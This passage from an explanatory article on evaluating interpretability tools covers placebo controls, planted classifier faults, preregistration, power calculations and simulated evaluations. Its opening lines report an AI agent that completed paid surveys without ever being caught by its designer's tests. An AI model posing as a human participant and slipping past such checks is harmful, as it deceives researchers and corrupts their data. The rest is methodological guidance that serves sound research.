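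Researchers also need to vary their tests and keep them secret. The agent whose designer knew the tests was never caught, though the designer did not try to get past reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

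## How to design an evaluation that can support its claim

What an experiment can show depends on the question participants answer, who they are, what the researchers compare them with and where the right answer comes from. The table compares ten of the experiments on these points.

| Experiment | Question | Participants | Comparison | Source of the right answer | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
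| Chang and colleagues | Which word doesn't belong? | Mechanical Turk workers | Guessing | The topic model | People can recognise many of a model's topics |
| Borowski and colleagues | Which photograph activates the unit? | 10 people in a laboratory | Ordinary photographs; no reference images | The unit's response | Photographs explain a unit's strongest responses better than synthetic images |
| Colin and colleagues | What will the model say about a new image? | Mechanical Turk workers | No heatmap; placebo | The model's output | Heatmaps can teach people that a model relies on the background |
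| Hase and Bansal | What will the model predict? | 32 students | The same students before they saw explanations | The model's output | Two explanations may help in some settings |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | What is the apartment worth? | 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers | Hidden coefficients; no model | Sale prices, or common sense for invented apartments | Visible coefficients can make people correct one kind of mistake less |
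| Buçinca and colleagues | Is the meal at least 30% fat? | Mechanical Turk workers | Proxy task; AI without explanations; no AI | The meal's true fat content | Ratings from this proxy task don't predict who will catch the AI's mistakes |
| Bansal and colleagues | Is the review positive? Which exam answer is right? | 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers | The AI's answer and confidence | Known labels and answers | On these tasks, explanations add little or nothing to confidence scores |
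| Adebayo and colleagues (2020) | Is the model ready to sell? | 54 people, mostly with machine-learning experience | A sound model | Planted fault | People with heatmaps reject some faulty models |
| Casper and colleagues | Which of these eight triggers is it? | 1,000 crowdworkers | Guessing; other methods | Planted trojan | Some methods reveal visible objects as triggers when the affected output is known |
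| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Is the purchase fraudulent? | 3 fraud analysts | Score alone; two placebos | Past purchases | No evidence that explanations helped these analysts |

The two studies of planted faults had firm right answers, but neither included a group that worked without the tools. A better study would combine planted faults with the comparison groups that Colin and Amarasinghe used. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a commercial tool that draws heatmaps for image classifiers helps people find faults.

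### The claim and the task

The claim that a tool "helps people find faults" is too vague to test. Chen and Talwalkar recommend starting with a concrete use, which may require working with the tool's users, before choosing explanations and baselines. For example, the user could be an engineer checking an animal classifier before release. The claim would then be that she can tell more often with the tool than without it whether the classifier relies on something other than the animal. Results from crowdworkers would support this claim only for lay people.

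The researcher trains 60 classifiers on photographs of ten animals. In 30 of them she plants a cue, such as a blue tag in the corner of every zebra photograph, using a different cue each time. She confirms that each faulty classifier relies on its cue and that the other 30 don't, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their spurious score. A participant then sees eight photographs with one classifier's labels and says whether the classifier relies on something other than the animal. Half of the classifiers are faulty, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

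The tool can fail this test because tagged zebras appear on the page whether or not the classifier uses the tag, so noticing a tag isn't enough. The heatmaps have to highlight the tag more for the faulty classifier, and in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues they often barely did. A tool that only makes people suspicious will also fail, because answering "yes" every time scores 50%. The trojan experiments didn't guard against this, since participants couldn't answer that there was no trojan.

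*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* describes another option, in which people see two models that perform about equally well and try to pick the one without the bug. This keeps a general tendency to call models faulty from affecting the results, but engineers seldom have a bug-free version of their classifier to compare it with.

### Four groups

The researcher assigns each participant at random to one of four groups, which see:

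- only the eight photographs and the classifier's labels
- the same page with 12 more photographs and their labels
- the same page with placebo heatmaps, drawn for a different classifier picked at random
- the same page with the tool's heatmaps for the classifier in question

If the tool beats the bare page, something about it helps, but perhaps only because heatmaps make people look longer. Beating the placebo shows that the information in the heatmaps matters. The extra photographs are included because they cost almost nothing to produce and might expose the fault on their own, for example if the classifier labels a tagged lion "zebra". A company that wants to claim its tool is worth buying should have to show that it works better than the extra photographs.

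Each participant should see only one kind of material. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) had people predict a model's outputs from tables of data. Those who had trained with explanations did better than those who had never seen any, even when the explanations were no longer on the screen. If people in the fault study moved from the tool to the bare page, they might still use what they had learned from the tool.

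Everything else has to be the same in every group, including the classifiers, the photographs and the labels. In the fraud study, the purchases differed between conditions because the same three analysts worked under all of them and were not meant to see a purchase twice. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) later calculated how the fraud model alone would have done on each set. It would have lost 10.2% of the possible revenue on the purchases shown with TreeInterpreter explanations and 16.4% on those shown with LIME. The intervals around these figures overlap, but the analysts' poor revenue with LIME may partly reflect harder purchases.

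### Practice, test items and balance

Participants need practice, because few of them will have seen a heatmap. In this study they judge six practice classifiers with feedback, then 20 test classifiers without it. The practice cues must not reappear in the test. Otherwise someone who learned to look for blue tags would score well without being able to find any other fault.

The labels must also be balanced, or people may judge the classifiers by their labels instead of the heatmaps, as they mostly did in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues. Each page should show four right labels and four wrong ones, whether the classifier is sound or faulty. The researcher can do this by including four tagged zebras, which both kinds of classifier label correctly, and four ordinary mistakes on untagged photographs.

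The tool stays on the screen during the test, since the engineer would have it in front of her. This is a valid test only if the tool doesn't give away the answer. In the *CoAX* experiment, some participants saw a bar for each feature, pointing towards one of the two possible outputs. They soon learned to add up the bars and choose the longer side, which gave them the model's output without any knowledge of the model. When the bars were gone, only 32% to 65% still used this strategy, depending on the dataset, by reconstructing the bars from memory. The rest relied on a few features that seemed to matter. Heatmaps in the fault study don't give away the answer in this way, but a tool that printed "possible shortcut detected" would, and testing it would measure whether people believe its warnings.

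### Fixing the analysis in advance

The researcher preregisters her methods and analysis plan as well as her hypotheses. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that this limits researchers' freedom to try several analyses and report the one that worked. If a tool does nothing and a researcher tests five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The paper cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments, in which 97% of the original results were statistically significant but only 36% of the replications were, and the effects were about half as large.

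The main outcome here is the share of the 20 test classifiers that a participant judges correctly. The researcher also reports how often people catch faulty classifiers and how often they mistake sound ones for faulty, because a tool could improve one rate and worsen the other. She asks participants to type what they think each faulty classifier relies on, which shows whether they found the cue or only sensed that something was wrong.

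Ratings can be worth collecting but should not be the main outcome. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-item questionnaire about how predictable a system feels and gave it to 200 people who used a text classifier. Explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how well people predicted it. When the system was made more random, people predicted it less well but did not find it less predictable. Chen and Talwalkar report that in a study of matching papers to peer reviewers, most people who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful but made worse decisions than people who saw none.

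The plan must also state who will be excluded. The safest approach is to screen people before assigning them to groups, using the same questions for everyone. If the questions are about heatmaps that only some groups see, the people left in each group may differ in ability. Screening also narrows the claim a study can support. Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned away 165 people who failed a comprehension test and kept 335, so their results describe the two thirds who understood the instructions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment on how people misread explanations, excluded only 4 of 320 participants for failing two attention checks.

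The researcher should name one main comparison, such as the tool against the placebo. If she would count beating either the placebo or the extra photographs as success, the tool has two chances to succeed, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold. If the tool has to beat both, the usual 5% threshold is fine, but the study is less likely to succeed. With an 80% chance of passing each test, the chance of passing both is between 60% and 80%.

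Researchers can change their plans as long as they report the change. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) had committed to choosing its sample size from the effect in a pilot study. That effect was close to zero, which would have required an unrealistic number of people, so the paper set the number another way and reported the change. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI evaluations, includes how researchers chose the sample size and handled multiple comparisons.

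### How many people

*Power* is the chance that a study will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose the placebo group scores 50% and the tool would have to raise this to 60% to be worth using. If every answer were independent, the number of answers needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

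Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385. A slightly different version in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations for medical researchers, gives 388.

The answers aren't independent, because someone who understands the heatmaps will tend to be right again and again. Twenty answers from one person therefore tell the researcher less than one answer from each of 20 people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a correction for the same problem with students who share a class, called the *design effect*:

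design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

In the fault study, m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. With 20 answers and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The researcher needs 385 × 2.9, or about 1,117 answers per group, which requires 56 people. *Explanation Navigator* reached a similar number, 53 per condition, by assuming what psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

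A researcher who ignored the correlation between answers from the same person and collected 385 answers from 20 people would have the equivalent of only 133 independent answers, and the power would be about 38%. If she also analysed the answers as independent, a useless tool would appear to have a significant effect about 25% of the time.

Asking each person more questions helps only a little. With 40 answers each, the study would still need 48 people per group, and even with an unlimited number of answers it would need 39. The correlation itself matters much more:

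| Correlation within a person | Design effect | Answers per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 385 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 751 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1,117 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 1,848 | 93 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 2,580 | 129 |

Assuming a correlation of 0.1 may be too optimistic for a tool that only some people learn to use. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked Mechanical Turk workers 15 test questions each about whether increasing one feature would raise a model's output. The scores of the 20 workers without explanations were about as spread out as guessing would produce. The scores of the 20 who saw LIME explanations varied so much that the correlation must have been around 0.3, and Chen and colleagues believe that many of these workers, but not all, had worked out how to use the explanations. These are rough estimates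 from small groups, but they suggest that a good tool can raise the correlation, and with it the number of people a study needs.

The size of the expected effect matters even more. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 55% would take 227 people per group, compared with 56 for an improvement from 50% to 60%. Careless participants also increase the number needed. Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated that 14% of their participants were answering at random, even after screening. By the dilution formula for such answers, that rate would raise the 56 people per group to about 76.

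### How many faults

These calculations treat the classifiers as fixed. If all the participants judged the same three faulty classifiers, a large enough study could measure precisely how much the tool helps with those three. But it would provide little evidence about faults in general, because the tool might work for tags but not for textures. In the trojan experiments, people found some triggers easily, but no method revealed the style trojans.

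Statisticians handle this by treating the classifiers as a random sample too, just like the people. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, explain how to do this in psychology experiments where many people respond to many words. For the fault study, the model would be

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁T + uᵢ + wⱼ + vⱼT

T is 1 for people who have the tool and 0 for people who have the placebo, so β₁ is the tool's average effect. The other terms are *random effects*. uᵢ allows for person i being better or worse at the task than average, wⱼ for classifier j being easier or harder, and vⱼ for the tool helping more or less with that classifier. If every group judges the same classifiers, differences in difficulty mostly cancel out, but differences in how much the tool helps do not.

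Suppose the tool's benefit averages 10 percentage points but varies between classifiers with a standard deviation of 10 points. With n people per group and J classifiers, the standard error of the average benefit, in points, is roughly

SE = √(710/n + 10²/J)

The 710 comes from the calculation above, with 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1. For 80% power, the standard error can be at most 10/2.8, or about 3.6 points. Adding people reduces only the first part, so with three classifiers the standard error cannot fall below 10/√3, or about 5.8 points.

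| Classifiers | Standard error with unlimited people | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 points | No number is enough |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 260 |
| 20 | 2.2 points | 92 |
| 60 | 1.3 points | 65 |

The 3,800 participants in the apartment experiments could not make up for having only three unusual apartments. To avoid this problem, the researcher trains 60 classifiers even though each person judges only 20. She can then draw many different sets of 20, half of them faulty, and give each set to one person in every group.

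The formula is an approximation, and with few classifiers the true requirement is higher. Brysbaert and Stevens drew repeated samples from a very large experiment and found that the effect was significant less often than a similar formula predicted. The researcher can check her own plan in the same way, by repeatedly simulating results with a known effect and running the planned analysis on each set.

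Some researchers instead run one analysis on each person's average and another on each item's average. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, which discusses the same problem in brain imaging, reports that this is better than ignoring the items but still doesn't keep the false positive rate at the intended level. A team that repeats the study should also plant new faults. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs new stimuli as well as new people, in case the original result depended on oddities of the first set.

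Brysbaert and Stevens also warn that an expected effect size taken from earlier work can mislead. Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, and the same effect looks larger in those units when each person answers more questions, because their average score becomes less noisy. In one experiment that timed people deciding whether a string of letters was a word, the effect was 0.19 standard deviations with 20 words per person and 0.87 with 420. The same problem affects meta-analyses that pool standardised effects from studies with different numbers of questions.

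### Reporting a null result

Suppose the tool group scores 57% and the placebo group 55%. With a standard error of 3.6 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to +9 points. The difference isn't significant, but the researcher can't conclude that the tool doesn't help, because the data are compatible with an improvement of 9 points. They count against an improvement of 10 points, the smallest she considered worthwhile. She should report the interval so that readers with a different threshold can judge for themselves.

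To claim that an interpretability tool makes no practical difference, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. She chooses in advance the smallest difference that would matter in either direction, then checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside those limits. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* used this test in an experiment on whether people contribute differently to a group when they believe a member is an AI. The limits were 5 tokens in either direction (5% of what each person had to spend), and the interval ruled out effects larger than about 4 tokens.

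It takes a larger study to show that a tool is useless than to show that it is very useful. In the fault study, the 90% interval would run from −4 to +8 points, which is too wide to show equivalence within 5 points. To have an 80% chance of showing this when the tool has no effect, the researcher would need more than four times as many people and classifiers.

### What it costs, and how to screen tools first

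With 65 people in each of four groups, the study needs 260 participants. If each takes half an hour, wages come to about $1,600 at the $12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, or $3,200 at the $24.40 paid in *Explanation Navigator*, plus the platform's fees. Each additional tool adds $400 to $800, so someone comparing 16 kinds of heatmap will want to rule out most of them before recruiting participants.

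Chen and colleagues propose doing this with simulated evaluations, or SimEvals. The researcher trains a machine-learning model to predict the right answer from exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation. If the model does well on new examples, the explanation contains useful information. The model serves a similar purpose to Hullman's ideal decision-maker, although it learns from a limited number of examples.

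They compared such models with Mechanical Turk workers, 20 per condition, on two tasks. The first was the question about increasing a feature. The second was to decide whether someone had damaged the training data by filling in missing ages with the average age. The explanations included GAMs, models that show each feature's contribution directly. The table gives the simulated results for the largest amount of data the researchers tried.

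| Task | Explanation | Simulated participant | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Are the data damaged? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulation separated the explanations that helped workers from those that didn't. Screening has to use the real task, because LIME was the best explanation for one question and little use for the other. But even with the best explanations, workers were far less accurate than the simulation, so a good simulated score shows only that an explanation contains the information needed to answer the question.

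A poor score is a better reason to drop a tool, except when people could use knowledge that the simulation lacks. Anyone who sees a heatmap highlight a blue tag knows that tags aren't part of a zebra, but a trained model would have to learn this from examples of faulty classifiers. For images, the researcher would have to train many more classifiers to provide those examples, so some of the money saved on participants would go to computing.

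Martin and colleagues tried the method on the fraud study. The simulations, like the analysts' results, showed no significant difference between the three explanations and the score alone. Martin and colleagues see this agreement as initial evidence for the method, but it is weak, because the intervals were wide and two imprecise studies will often both find no significant difference. The simulations predicted the analysts' decisions on individual purchases no better than the fraud model's own score did.

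*CoAX* goes further and tries to imitate how people reason. Bin Rawshan and colleagues first had 20 students think aloud while predicting a model's outputs and identified four strategies, such as adding up the bars or recalling similar cases. They then wrote a program for each strategy, with limits on memory and attention, and fitted the programs to the answers of the 335 online participants. The programs' average scores correlated at 0.99 with the participants' scores, though the researchers had fitted the programs to those same people. The programs generally matched individual answers better than standard machine-learning models did. But on a measure that penalises extra adjustable parameters, two of the three simpler models did better for people who saw the signed bars.

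The group then used simulated participants to explore questions that would be expensive to test with real ones. In one virtual experiment, showing more features made the model harder to predict without explanations but easier to predict with signed bars. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present such results as hypotheses and say that conclusions still require real participants. Applying the method to a new task also takes work, because researchers must first find out how people approach that task. The four strategies come from a task of predicting outputs from tables and may not apply to finding faults with heatmaps.

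A small pilot with real people is usually more useful. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which people chose the best heatmaps for photographs of animals. The pilot led the team to use ten animals that everyone recognises. The methods' different drawing styles also confused people in the pilot, so the team redrew all the heatmaps in the same style. Otherwise, participants might have chosen heatmaps for their drawing style.

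A pilot of the fault study could show whether the instructions make sense, how long the task takes and whether the placebo looks convincing. It couldn't show whether the tool works, because with ten people per group the standard error of the difference would be more than 8 points, and a useful tool could easily look harmful.

### When a simpler task is enough

Even the fault study simplifies an engineer's job, with lay participants, planted cues and a yes-or-no answer. Such tasks make sense early on because it is hard to arrange studies of professionals doing their real work. Chen and Talwalkar recall that analysts in the fraud study had to take time out of their normal work, yet none of the explanations helped.

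For their next project, on matching papers to reviewers, Chen and Talwalkar's group therefore began with a simplified task designed with an expert on peer review. This task was enough to show that standard explanations made decisions worse. It also gave early support to an alternative that highlighted passages where the submitted paper resembled the reviewer's own work. This method doesn't explain the model, but people who used it did better than those given standard explanations or no explanation. The group plans to test it in more realistic conditions.

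A simplified task is easiest to justify if participants make the same kind of judgement as the real user, from the same information. Buçinca and colleagues deliberately broke this condition by having people predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and the ratings reversed. In the fault study, participants and engineers both have to decide whether a classifier relies on the wrong thing. Asking participants which heatmap they prefer would be easier, but engineers don't have to make that judgement.

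The researcher also needs some evidence that results on the simple task carry over to the real one. Ideally, someone has tested a few tools on both tasks and found that the same ones did best. If nobody has, she can run the simple task with a small group of engineers as well as with crowdworkers. If the tool helps both groups by a similar amount, crowdworkers are a reasonable substitute for engineers in tests of later versions. But a small group can reveal only a large difference between engineers and crowdworkers, so the crowdworkers' results would remain provisional.

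How good this evidence has to be depends on the decision. A researcher choosing which of ten tools to develop further can use a task that identifies the better tools most of the time, although they may discard a tool that only experts can use. A test on novices would have led them to discard the Quizbowl explanations for this reason. Before telling a hospital that a tool will help its staff catch a faulty classifier, the researcher needs to test the tool with that hospital's staff, on classifiers like the ones they use.
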